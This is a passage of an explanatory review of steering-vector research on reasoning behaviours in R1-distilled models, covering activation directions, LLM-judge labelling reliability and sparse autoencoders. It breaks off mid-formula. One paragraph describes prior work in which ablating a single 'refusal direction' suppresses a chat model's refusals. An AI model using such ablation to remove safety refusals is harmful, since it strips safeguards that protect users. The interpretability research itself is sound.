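# Finding and steering directions for backtracking, uncertainty and example-testing in R1-distilled reasoning models

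## Background: distilled reasoning models and directions in activation space

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, before it gives its final answer. Examples include OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. *Base Models Know How to Reason* (2025) notes that such models do far better on hard reasoning benchmarks than their base models. Within a trace, the model often drops its current approach and tries another (backtracking), states how sure it is (uncertainty estimation), or makes up a case to check its working hypothesis (example testing).

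In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that, in three small models, each of these behaviours corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. Adding or subtracting the direction made the behaviour more or less common.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

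The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes a forerunner, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. A program rewarded the model for a correct answer and for enclosing its reasoning trace in a pair of tags, but not for reasoning in any particular way. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer.

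DeepSeek tracked the change by counting reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", from a list that three people drew up. The frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common in bursts after step 8,000.

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand cleaned-up traces. Human annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". According to the paper, the vivid style of the traces mostly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". The "Hmm" and "Wait" in an R1 trace are therefore partly a product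 of this engineered style. A direction that separates backtracking from other text could capture that style along with the change of approach, or instead of it.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 examples for this. About 600,000 of them contain reasoning and came from an intermediate checkpoint of R1. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt, kept only the correct ones, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 examples cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. Mathematics makes up almost half of the set, and the average mathematics example is about 6,100 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

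DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this material for two to three passes. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The six R1-distilled models are dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, and range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table gives each model's starting point, its average single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, and what Venhoff and colleagues used it for. "Counting" here means measuring how often each behaviour occurs without steering. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not write long traces, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024.

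| R1-distilled model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | Use in the steering study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% | counting and steering |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% | none |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | counting and steering |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% | counting |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% | counting and steering |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% | counting |

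DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning to turn the starting models into the six distilled ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, also distinguishes training a small model on R1's outputs from running reinforcement learning on the small model directly. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size.

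According to *Base Models Know How to Reason*, reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to coordinate mechanisms its base model already has, whereas supervised distillation adds new ones. If that is right, a direction found in an R1-distilled model may have no counterpart in a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning.

Researchers use the distilled models anyway, for practical reasons. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can read and change the activations while the model is generating text, which a commercial chat interface does not allow. The smaller models run on modest hardware. The distilled models' traces are long, visible and mostly in plain English. DeepSeek wrote that it hoped the models would help researchers understand how long chains of thought work. But the distilled models are small and date from January 2025, so results about them may not hold for the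 strongest models of 2026.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time. It turns each token so far into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it and repeats.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the standard description of what happens between the layers. Each layer of a transformer, the architecture behind these models, reads from a running vector at each token position and adds its output back to it. This running vector is the residual stream. After layer $\ell$, at token position $t$, it is simply a sum:

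$$x_\ell(t) = e(t) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} f_k(t)$$

Here $e(t)$ is the initial vector for the token and $f_k(t)$ is what layer $k$ adds. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, where it stays unless a later layer removes it. Adding a vector after layer 12 therefore changes the input to every later layer, much as if layer 12 had added the vector. The stream also has no privileged set of axes, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing what the model computes. So there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to represent backtracking, and researchers look for directions that combine many coordinates.

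If $r$ is a unit vector, the dot product $x \cdot r$ measures how far an activation $x$ lies along it. Saying that a behaviour corresponds to the direction $r$ means that $x \cdot r$ tends to be higher where the behaviour occurs, and that raising $x \cdot r$ makes the behaviour more likely. The first claim can be true without the second, because $x \cdot r$ can correlate with the behaviour without affecting it. Steering experiments test the second claim.

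### Difference of means and steering

The usual way to get a candidate direction is to take a difference of means. Let $D^+$ be a set of samples that show the behaviour and $D^-$ a comparison set, and let $a(p)$ be the activation for sample $p$ at some chosen place in the model. The vector is

$$u = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{p \in D^+} a(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{p \in D^-} a(p)$$

If a toy model's activations had two dimensions and averaged (3, 1) where it backtracks and (1, 1) elsewhere, the difference would be (2, 0), which points along the first axis. Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets have in common but keeps every difference between them. If the backtracking sentences also come late in the trace, or start with "Wait", the vector will reflect that too.

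Ideally $D^-$ would match $D^+$ in everything but the behaviour. Reasoning traces rarely come in such matched pairs, and a common substitute, which Venhoff and colleagues adopt, is to let $D^-$ be the full dataset, including the samples that show the behaviour. This matters less than one might fear. Let $\pi$ be the share of samples with the behaviour, $\mu_+$ their mean and $\mu_0$ the mean of the rest. If every sample carries equal weight, the overall mean is $\pi\mu_+ + (1-\pi)\mu_0$, and subtracting it from $\mu_+$ gives

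$$u = (1-\pi)(\mu_+ - \mu_0)$$

This vector points in the same direction as the difference between the samples with the behaviour and those without it, but is shorter. If the behaviour is rare, the two vectors are almost the same length.

Steering then adds the direction to the residual stream while the model writes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the operation in its plainest form:

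$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Positive steering adds the vector and negative steering subtracts it. A related operation, ablation, replaces $x_t$ with $x_t - (x_t \cdot r)\,r$, which sets the activation's component along $r$ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, so it can push that component well below zero, to values the unsteered model may rarely produce. A drop in backtracking under subtraction is therefore weaker evidence about how the unsteered model works than the same drop under ablation.

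Steering is older than reasoning models. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) traces it back to the Plug-and-Play Language Model, which used a separate classifier to detect an attribute in the text and shifted the activations towards it. Later researchers extracted steering vectors from a frozen model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner and colleagues used just one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", added the result during generation, and got more completions about love. They took this as evidence that models use linear features, because adding values to roughly chosen places in memory would make most computer programs produce nonsense.

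Later work averaged activations over many examples, which gave the difference of means its present form. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues used it to study how chat models refuse requests. They averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and took the difference at each layer and at several token positions. From these candidates they chose the vector that best suppressed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. Venhoff and colleagues use a similar method, with behaviours inside a reasoning trace in place of harmful and harmless prompts.

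According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering is attractive because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adds little computation. As the title suggests, though, steering vectors do not always work. Successful steering also needs careful interpretation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses both addition and ablation to test whether a direction is relevant to refusal, but does not claim that the model refuses by means of that direction. By that standard, a vector that produces more backtracking can be used to control backtracking, but it remains open whether the unsteered model uses the same direction when it backtracks.

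### The steering study and its versions

*Understanding reasoning in thinking language models via steering vectors* began as a workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference held in Singapore in April. Oxford's repository dates this version to 5 March. At that stage, Venhoff and colleagues presented the work mainly as a study of how reasoning models differ from models like GPT-4o. They used 300 tasks in ten categories and tested their vectors on two R1-distilled models.

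By the version of 24 June 2025, the emphasis had shifted to control. The comparison with GPT-4o was now a preliminary step, in which Venhoff and colleagues read 100 traces from R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o to decide which behaviours to study. They had also increased the number of tasks to 500. To count behaviours, they compared five R1-distilled models with five ordinary Qwen and Llama models. For steering, they used three models (Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-14B and Llama-8B). The text still refers to "both" models in several places, and one paragraph names only Qwen-14B and Llama-8B as the models under analysis, but the layer-selection and steering results cover all three.

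Two of their settings limit what can be learned from the traces. They cut each response off at 1,000 tokens, a small fraction of the length of the mathematics examples these models were trained on, so they may have missed behavior late in the traces on harder tasks. They also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. DeepSeek had found that greedy decoding makes long-output reasoning models repeat themselves more, so it evaluated its own models with random sampling. A model caught in a loop can look as though it keeps reconsidering, so repetition could be mistaken for backtracking.

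The procedure runs as follows:

1. An R1-distilled model answers the 500 tasks, and the researchers collect its reasoning traces.
2. GPT-4o, acting as an LLM judge, splits each trace into labelled segments and gives each segment one of six behaviour categories: initializing, deduction, adding knowledge, example testing, uncertainty estimation or backtracking.
3. For each behaviour they want to steer, the researchers choose which tokens to use and record the residual stream there.
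4. They take a difference of means at every layer, which gives one candidate steering vector per layer.
5. They choose a layer with attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of how much a change to an activation would change the output.
6. They add or subtract the chosen vector while the model works through 50 new tasks.
7. They label the new traces and compare how much of the text shows the behaviour with and without steering.

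## Labelling the sentences of a reasoning trace

Researchers have to find the behaviour in the text before they can take a difference of means, and Venhoff and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this. Its labels determine which activations go into each steering vector, and GPT-4o also labels the steered traces used to test the vector. A consistent labelling mistake could therefore affect both the vector and its test. If GPT-4o labelled every "Wait" as backtracking, for example, the method could produce a vector that makes the model write "Wait" more often, and then count each extra "Wait" as backtracking.

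### The tasks

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 tasks, which cover ten categories: mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, verbal logic, pattern recognition, lateral thinking, causal reasoning, probabilistic thinking, systems thinking, creative problem solving and scientific reasoning. Some have a single right answer, while the creative problems are open-ended.

The variety is useful because if the backtracking segments come from riddles, card problems and questions about complex systems, their average should be less influenced by any one subject. But the tasks may be too easy. Venhoff and colleagues print labelled responses to two problems, an old riddle and a textbook question about drawing hearts from a deck of cards. Both kinds of puzzle probably appear many times in the models' training data. On a familiar puzzle, a model may write "Wait" out of habit, even though its approach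 hasn't failed.

### The six categories and the prompt

The paper defines each behaviour category for the reader and again, more briefly, in the prompt for GPT-4o. The table paraphrases both definitions.

| Category | Definition for the reader | Definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Initializing | rephrasing the task and giving first thoughts, usually at the start | rephrasing the task and giving first thoughts |
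| Deduction | drawing conclusions from the current approach and assumptions | taking a deductive step from them |
| Adding knowledge | bringing in outside knowledge to refine the reasoning | adding recalled facts to the current approach |
| Example testing | making up examples or scenarios to validate the working hypothesis | making up examples to test the current approach |
| Uncertainty estimation | explicitly stating confidence or uncertainty | stating uncertainty |
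| Backtracking | abandoning the current approach and exploring another | deciding to change approach |

Two of the differences matter. "I'm confident this is right" counts as uncertainty estimation under the definition given to the reader, but the prompt mentions only uncertainty. Announcing a change of approach is enough for backtracking under the prompt's definition, even if the model then carries on as before.

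GPT-4o receives a whole trace and must return the text with a label before each part and an end marker after it. The prompt gives one line per category and no worked examples. GPT-4o may not use other labels, but it may leave out any text at the end that fits none of them. The prompt does not require GPT-4o to copy the trace word for word.

A sentence that contains several behaviours should become several labelled segments. In the card problem, the model writes that it remembers such problems often involve combinations, "so maybe I should start by recalling how combinations work." GPT-4o labelled the first half as "adding knowledge" and the second half as "deduction". A segment can also be longer than a sentence. In the same response, one "adding knowledge" segment states the size of the deck and the number of hearts in it.

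The scheme has no category for planning the next step or checking a result, both of which are common in reasoning traces. GPT-4o therefore has to give such sentences one of the existing labels. In the card problem, it labelled "Let me write that down" and "Let me calculate that" as initializing, although both come well after the start.

One label in the card problem is also debatable. The model divides 52 by 6, gets 8.666..., and writes that maybe it should compute the result step by step. It then multiplies first and divides last. GPT-4o labelled the sentence uncertainty estimation, but it could equally be small-scale backtracking, since the model switches from one method of calculation to another.

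### A riddle, label by label

The riddle describes something that has cities but no houses, forests but no trees, and rivers but no water. The answer is a map. Venhoff and colleagues print a response from DeepSeek-R1 itself, followed by GPT-4o's labelled version. The table shortens the 14 segments of the labelled version, and its last column compares each one with the printed response.

| | Segment | Label | In the printed response? |
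|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Okay, so I came across this riddle" | initializing | yes |
| 2 | takes up the part about cities | deduction | yes |
| 3 | cities have buildings and roads, so this must represent a city | adding knowledge | yes |
| 4 | maybe a city without residential buildings, but that fits poorly | example testing | yes |
| 5 | "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities" | backtracking | yes |
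| 6 | takes up the part about forests | deduction | yes |
| 7 | forests are made of trees, so this is not really a forest | adding knowledge | yes |
| 8 | maybe a deforested area, but nobody would call that a forest | example testing | no |
| 9 | "That might be a stretch, though." | uncertainty estimation | no |
| 10 | takes up the part about rivers | deduction | reworded |
| 11 | rivers have flowing water, so this may represent a river | adding knowledge | reworded |
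| 12 | maybe a dry riverbed, but that is no longer a river | example testing | no |
| 13 | the answer must contain symbols of all three | deduction | reworded |
| 14 | a map fits | deduction | yes |

Segments 4 and 5 show the intended difference between example testing and backtracking. In segment 4, the model tries a specific case, a city without homes, and rejects it. In segment 5, it stops looking for a kind of city and starts looking for something that depicts one.

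Other labels fit less closely. Segments 2, 6 and 10 are labelled "deduction" but mostly introduce the next part of the riddle, so "deduction" seems to serve as the default. Segment 3 recalls a fact and then draws a conclusion from it, so under the prompt's rule it should have been split into two segments.

The two texts also differ in content. The labelled version has three segments that the printed response lacks, including the only uncertainty estimation and two of the three cases of example testing. It leaves out the printed response's remark that the forest might be symbolic. Either GPT-4o rewrote the text as it labelled it, or the paper pairs two different versions of the response.

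If GPT-4o did rewrite it, the labels are hard to use. The activations belong to the tokens of the original trace, so a program has to find each labelled segment's text in that trace and convert the match into token positions. A search for "Maybe it's a dry riverbed" would find nothing in the printed response. The program could skip the segment, but that loses data, and it would lose more of the hesitant sentences if GPT-4o rewords them more often than plain ones. It could use the closest match, but it might then average over the wrong tokens. Or the researchers could run the model over the labelled text, but then they would record activations for sentences the model never wrote.

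Numbering the sentences beforehand and asking the judge only for a label per number avoids these problems. But even a correctly placed label describes only one run, and the model may not show the behaviour at that position if it generates the continuation again.

### How often the behaviours occur without steering

Venhoff and colleagues used the labels to compare five R1-distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 randomly chosen tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, and the ordinary models 14.4. Backtracking, uncertainty estimation and, by a smaller margin, example testing made up larger shares of the distilled models' sentences, while adding knowledge made up a larger share of the ordinary models' sentences. The shares for initializing and deduction were similar.

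These figures are shares of sentences, and the distilled models wrote 1.9 times as many sentences as the ordinary models. An equal share of deduction therefore means almost twice as many deductive sentences. The distilled models' smaller share of added knowledge means fewer sentences of that kind only if it is below about 52% of the ordinary models' share. The 1,000-token limit probably also cut off more of the distilled models' text, in which case the real difference in length is larger.

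The comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation, because most of the ordinary models are instruction-tuned, while most of the distilled models started from versions without that tuning. The identity of the smallest baseline is also unclear, since it is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the text but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in the chart. Still, the difference in backtracking and uncertainty fits what DeepSeek saw when it counted reflective words during R1-Zero's training.

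Venhoff and colleagues also used the comparison to choose which behaviours to steer. They left out initializing and deduction because both kinds of model show them about equally. They added that initializing happens once, at the start, and that deduction is fundamental to any language model, so steering either would make little conceptual sense.

This is reasonable for deduction, especially if the label also serves as a default, because it would be hard to say what a trace with less deduction should look like. The argument about initializing is sound for the behaviour as defined, but GPT-4o did not follow the definition. In the card problem, it labelled three segments as initializing, two of them in the middle of the calculation. Excluding deduction and initializing leaves four behaviours to steer: backtracking, uncertainty estimation, example testing and adding knowledge.

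### Testing the labels against keywords

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed a behaviour or marked one that was not there, and they suggest using several models or human checks. They do not give an error rate. A month later, *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Venhoff and Nanda co-wrote, provided some numbers for backtracking. It used the same categories and the same judge on traces from the R1-distilled Llama-8B.

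They compared GPT-4o's labels with a keyword count that marks a sentence as backtracking if it contains "wait". Treating GPT-4o as correct, precision is the share of "wait" sentences that GPT-4o also labelled backtracking. Recall is the share of GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contain "wait". The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They repeated the comparison on text that the model wrote while they steered it towards backtracking.

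| Steering strength | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% | 54.2% |

Backtracking occurred in fewer than 2% of sentences on average, so labelling at random would give an F1 score of around 2%. The two methods clearly detect something in common. But even without steering, more than a third of the "wait" sentences were not backtracking according to GPT-4o, and more than a third of the sentences it labelled as backtracking did not contain "wait".

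Under strong steering, recall hardly changes, but precision drops by about 16 percentage points because GPT-4o labels a smaller share of the "wait" sentences as backtracking. The keyword count therefore overstates how much steering increases backtracking, as judged by GPT-4o's labels. The number of sentences GPT-4o labels as backtracking equals the number of "wait" sentences times precision divided by recall. Precision divided by recall is 0.98 without steering and 0.76 at strength 12, so a tenfold rise in "wait" sentences would correspond to slightly less than an eightfold rise in labelled backtracking.

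GPT-4o also makes mistakes. Ward and colleagues themselves read the sentences that the keyword count had picked out and judged about 83% of them to be real backtracking. If that figure holds for unsteered text, about 83 of every 100 "wait" sentences are real backtracking, but GPT-4o labels only 63 as such, so it misses at least 20. Because they read only sentences selected by the keyword, the 83% doesn't measure how much backtracking happens without the word "wait".

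They also found where some of the missing cases had gone: GPT-4o had labelled them as something else, such as uncertainty estimation. That kind of error does more harm than a random one. Suppose a share $q$ of the segments labelled uncertainty estimation are really backtracking. If $\mu$ is the overall mean activation and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_B$ are the true means for uncertainty and backtracking, the uncertainty vector comes out as

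$$u = (1-q)(\mu_U - \mu) + q(\mu_B - \mu)$$

The result is a mixture of the two true vectors, so mislabelling alone would make the directions for backtracking and uncertainty overlap. If the mislabelled segments were instead a random sample of the whole text, their mean would be close to $\mu$ and the second term would almost vanish, so the vector would be shorter but point the same way.

### Agreement between judges

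Venhoff and colleagues suggested using several judges as one remedy. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) used three small open models as judges: Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A program first split each trace into sentences. Each judge then gave every sentence exactly one label, and a majority vote decided the final label. The judges did not have to mark where a segment starts and ends, which removes much of the alignment problem, but a sentence containing two behaviours gets only one label.

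The six labels were strategy shifting, self-correction, uncertainty monitoring, verification, problem restatement and subgoal decomposition. Strategy shifting comes closest to backtracking, while self-correction means fixing a specific error.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate one would expect if the judges labelled independently, each keeping its own label frequencies, then

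$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The three judges had a kappa of 0.72, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether the model had fixed an error (self-correction) or changed its approach (strategy shifting), and any study of backtracking has to make this distinction too.

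A kappa of 0.72 shows that the three models apply the definitions in a similar way. Their labels could still be wrong if all three make the same mistake, such as relying too much on words like "wait". Agreement also doesn't show that the definitions capture the right behaviour. Gjølbye and colleagues give "Wait, let me check..." as an example of uncertainty monitoring, but Ward and colleagues' keyword count treats it as backtracking. Judges can therefore agree almost perfectly within each scheme even when the two schemes put the same sentence in different categories.

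The purpose of the labels also matters. Gjølbye and colleagues mainly needed to know how often each behaviour occurs in each problem, and the judges' rankings on these rates correlated at 0.85. Correct rates are not enough for a steering vector, which averages the activations of particular sentences. Two judges could label the same number of sentences as backtracking but choose different ones.

Agreement rates that aren't corrected for chance can make labelling methods look much more consistent than they are. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared how GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword method sorted reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and other. Every pair agreed on more than 85% of steps. But if most steps are "other", two methods can agree that often while disagreeing on much of the backtracking. If 2% of sentences are backtracking,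 Ward and colleagues' unsteered precision and recall imply that the keyword count and GPT-4o agree on 98.5% of sentences, but that their kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.63.

Studies also use different keywords. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* detects backtracking by searching for phrases such as "alternatively" and "another approach", but not "wait". These phrases fit the definition of backtracking as a change of approach better than "wait", which often marks only a pause or a doubt.

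### Agreement with people

Testing whether the judges are right requires comparing them with human readers, and few studies have done this for backtracking. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) did so with 60 traces from mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. Two people read 40 traces each, 20 of them the same. Agreement between the human readers and the LLM judge on whether a trace contained any backtracking had a kappa of 0.712. The two people's counts of backtracking on the shared traces had a rank correlation of 0.91.

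This is encouraging, but deciding whether a trace contains any backtracking is easier than finding the exact sentences. Even counting backtracks leaves room for interpretation. In the paper's example, a model suggests four approaches in a row, and a reader could count four backtracks, one that leads into uncertainty, or none.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang et al., 2026) tested labels on individual spans of text, which is closer to what a steering vector requires. GPT-5 gave each span one of eight labels, which included recall, deduction and arithmetic computation but not backtracking. Seven people, including three of the authors, then labelled 84 spans, with three people per span. At least two of the three agreed on 81 spans. GPT-5 matched the majority label on 64 of the 84 (76.2%), with a kappa of 0.715. Agreement among the people, measured by a version of kappa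 for several raters, was 0.666. GPT-5's error rate was therefore about what one would expect for categories that people also find somewhat unclear.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the labels without the model's activations. On Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the words of a span scored 0.849, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier given only the span's position in the trace scored 0.718, and one given the activations scored 0.937. Labels of this kind therefore correlate strongly with wording and position, but the activations carry additional information.

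Other studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on the label. *BiasTrace* (2026), which labels how models reason about social groups, kept labels with kappas between 0.30 and 0.84 and dropped two that fell below 0.30. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), a human and the open model GPT-OSS-120B labelled 56 steps taken by AI agents. They marked a similar number of spans per step (2.34 and 2.50) but agreed little on which steps contained reasoning. The model found it in 18 steps and the human in 8, with a kappa of 0.14.

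These results suggest that a single agreement figure would not be enough for the steering study's six categories, although none of them measures how well GPT-4o applied those categories. Example testing, in particular, has no check comparable to Ward and colleagues' for backtracking, and no obvious keyword to identify it.

### Finding categories by clustering

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, first released in October 2025, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-made categories with ones derived from the model's activations. They argued that sorting reasoning by reading traces is subjective and can miss patterns that are subtle or spread out.

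They started with 12,102 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark that covers many academic subjects. For each model, they split the reasoning traces into sentences, 430,122 in all, and averaged the activations within each sentence. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a vector using only a few active components and reconstructs the vector from them. If $x$ is the average activation for a sentence, the network computes

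$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. Here, TopK keeps only the three largest components of $z$. Sparse autoencoders usually have thousands of components, but these had between 5 and 50, so each one had to represent a broad type of sentence. The limit of three reflects an assumption that each sentence belongs to one to three categories.

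OpenAI's o4-mini read 200 example sentences per component and wrote a title and description. GPT-4.1-mini then scored each set of categories on how accurately it could sort sentences using the descriptions, how well sentences fitted their assigned category, and how distinct the categories were. Venhoff and colleagues tried six layers and ten sizes of category set for each model. Scores kept rising with the number of categories, but the gains levelled off at around 10 to 20, so six categories are probably too few by this measure.

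The October 2025 version lists 15 categories for the R1-distilled Llama-8B, 25 for Qwen-1.5B and 5 for Qwen-14B. Many of them separate kinds of sentence that the old scheme groups together. Llama-8B, for example, has separate categories for recalling formulas and recalling facts. It also has categories for planning next steps and verifying intermediate steps, which the original six did not cover.

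Uncertainty has its own category in Llama-8B ("Expressing Uncertainty") and Qwen-1.5B ("Acknowledging Uncertainty"), but no R1-distilled model in the lists has a category called backtracking or example testing. The closest matches to backtracking are "Verifying Intermediate Steps" in Llama-8B, with the example "Wait, but hold on, is that correct?", and "Self-correction cues" in Qwen-1.5B, with the example "Wait, but wait a second." Both examples express doubt about a step without switching to a new approach.

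The models may still have a direction for backtracking despite this result. Describing common sentences well reduces the autoencoder's total error the most, and a behaviour that occurs in fewer than 2% of sentences contributes little to that error. Backtracking may also take several sentences (a doubt, a rejection and a new attempt), in which case clustering single sentences would spread it over several categories. But the result raises the possibility that "backtracking" is a convenient name for a sequence of events and not a single kind of sentence.

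The later version of the paper adds two checks, both on a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, not distillation. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained its 15-category autoencoder from five random starting points, an average of 93.3% of the categories matched between runs. They counted two categories as a match if the cosine similarity of their vectors was above 0.7, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. However, they also report that the vectors of different categories within one autoencoder often had similarities close to 1. If the matching used the same vectors, a similarity above 0.7 is weak evidence that two categories are the same.

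For the other check, a person named the 15 categories without seeing o4-mini's titles. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one did not. When the names differed, the person tended to name the subject matter, such as calculating physical properties, while o4-mini tended to name a type of reasoning, such as applying known formulas. Venhoff and colleagues consider o4-mini's names more useful. But their prompt asked o4-mini for the "precise cognitive function" of the sentences, so it would probably have named a function even for sentences grouped by topic.

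The autoencoder finds directions that account for differences between sentences, but these directions do not necessarily cause a behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues therefore used the clusters only to decide which category a position belongs to, and trained separate steering vectors to produce the behaviours.

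## Choosing the tokens and computing each direction

A labelled segment can be a short phrase or several lines long, and each token in it has its own activation at every layer. To compute a direction from the labels, researchers have to choose which activations to average and what to subtract from the average. Different choices can produce different directions for backtracking, even from the same labels.

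### The token before the behaviour

For each labelled segment, Venhoff and colleagues take the token just before it and then the segment itself, up to ten tokens. The limit leaves out the later part of long segments, which tends to be about the details of the problem.

They include the preceding token because a model computes the probabilities for the next token from the residual stream at the current one. If a segment starts with "Wait", the model produced that word from the activations at the token before it, usually a full stop or a paragraph break. Whatever leads the model to start the behaviour must therefore be present in those activations.

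In these models, an activation depends only on the current token and those before it. The activation at the full stop before "Wait" can therefore reflect a tendency to write "Wait", but not the word's presence in the text. The activation at "Wait" itself also reflects that the word has been written.

In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied this position in the R1-distilled Llama-8B. They cut traces off just before a "wait" and used a crosscoder to break the activation at the last remaining token into learned features. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes two models' activations with one shared set of features, in this case 32,768 features for the distilled model and its base model.

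Let $M(x)$ be the total probability of "wait", in its various spellings, as the next token after the text $x$. The contribution of feature $j$ is the drop in that probability when the feature's activation $f_j$ is set to zero:

$$m_j(x) = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

Troitskii and colleagues estimated these contributions with gradients, which takes much less compute than switching off the features one by one. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most. They then steered with each of the 100 features on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. Some features made the model return to its first approach, some made it repeat that it didn't know, and others made it finish with an answer. Many of the features that raised the probability of "wait" made the model produce the word over and over.

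So the activation just before "wait" seems to carry information about what kind of reasoning comes next, as well as about the next word. The steering evidence is limited, though. Troitskii and colleagues tried only four of the features on a larger set of 100 competition mathematics problems. An LLM judge scored how well the text matched the expected behaviour and gave scores from 31 to 83, although the researchers thought it was too strict. In both tests they also steered many tokens (up to 200 on the single problem and the first 100 on the larger set), so they did not isolate the effect of the token before "wait".

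In a full window of ten tokens, the token before the behaviour starts contributes about a tenth of the average, and the rest comes from text in which the behaviour has already begun. The resulting vector therefore mostly reflects the model's activations during backtracking rather than just before it.

### The formula

Let $D$ be the full set of traces and $D_c$ the traces that contain at least one segment of category $c$. In trace $p$, let $T_c(p)$ be the token positions in the windows for category $c$, and $T(p)$ all the token positions. The residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ is $x_\ell(p,t)$. The first step is to average within each trace:

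$$\bar a_\ell^{\,c}(p) = \frac{1}{|T_c(p)|}\sum_{t \in T_c(p)} x_\ell(p,t), \qquad \bar a_\ell(p) = \frac{1}{|T(p)|}\sum_{t \in T(p)} x_\ell(p,t)$$

The second step is to average over traces and subtract:

$$u_\ell^{\,c} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{p \in D_c} \bar a_\ell^{\,c}(p) \; - \; m_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \bar a_\ell(p)$$

Here $m_\ell$ is the mean activation over the whole dataset, including the text that shows the behaviour. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) call this kind of subtraction mean-centring in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Without it, the averages for backtracking and deduction would point in nearly the same direction because of the component they share.

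The last step rescales the vector to the length of the mean activation:

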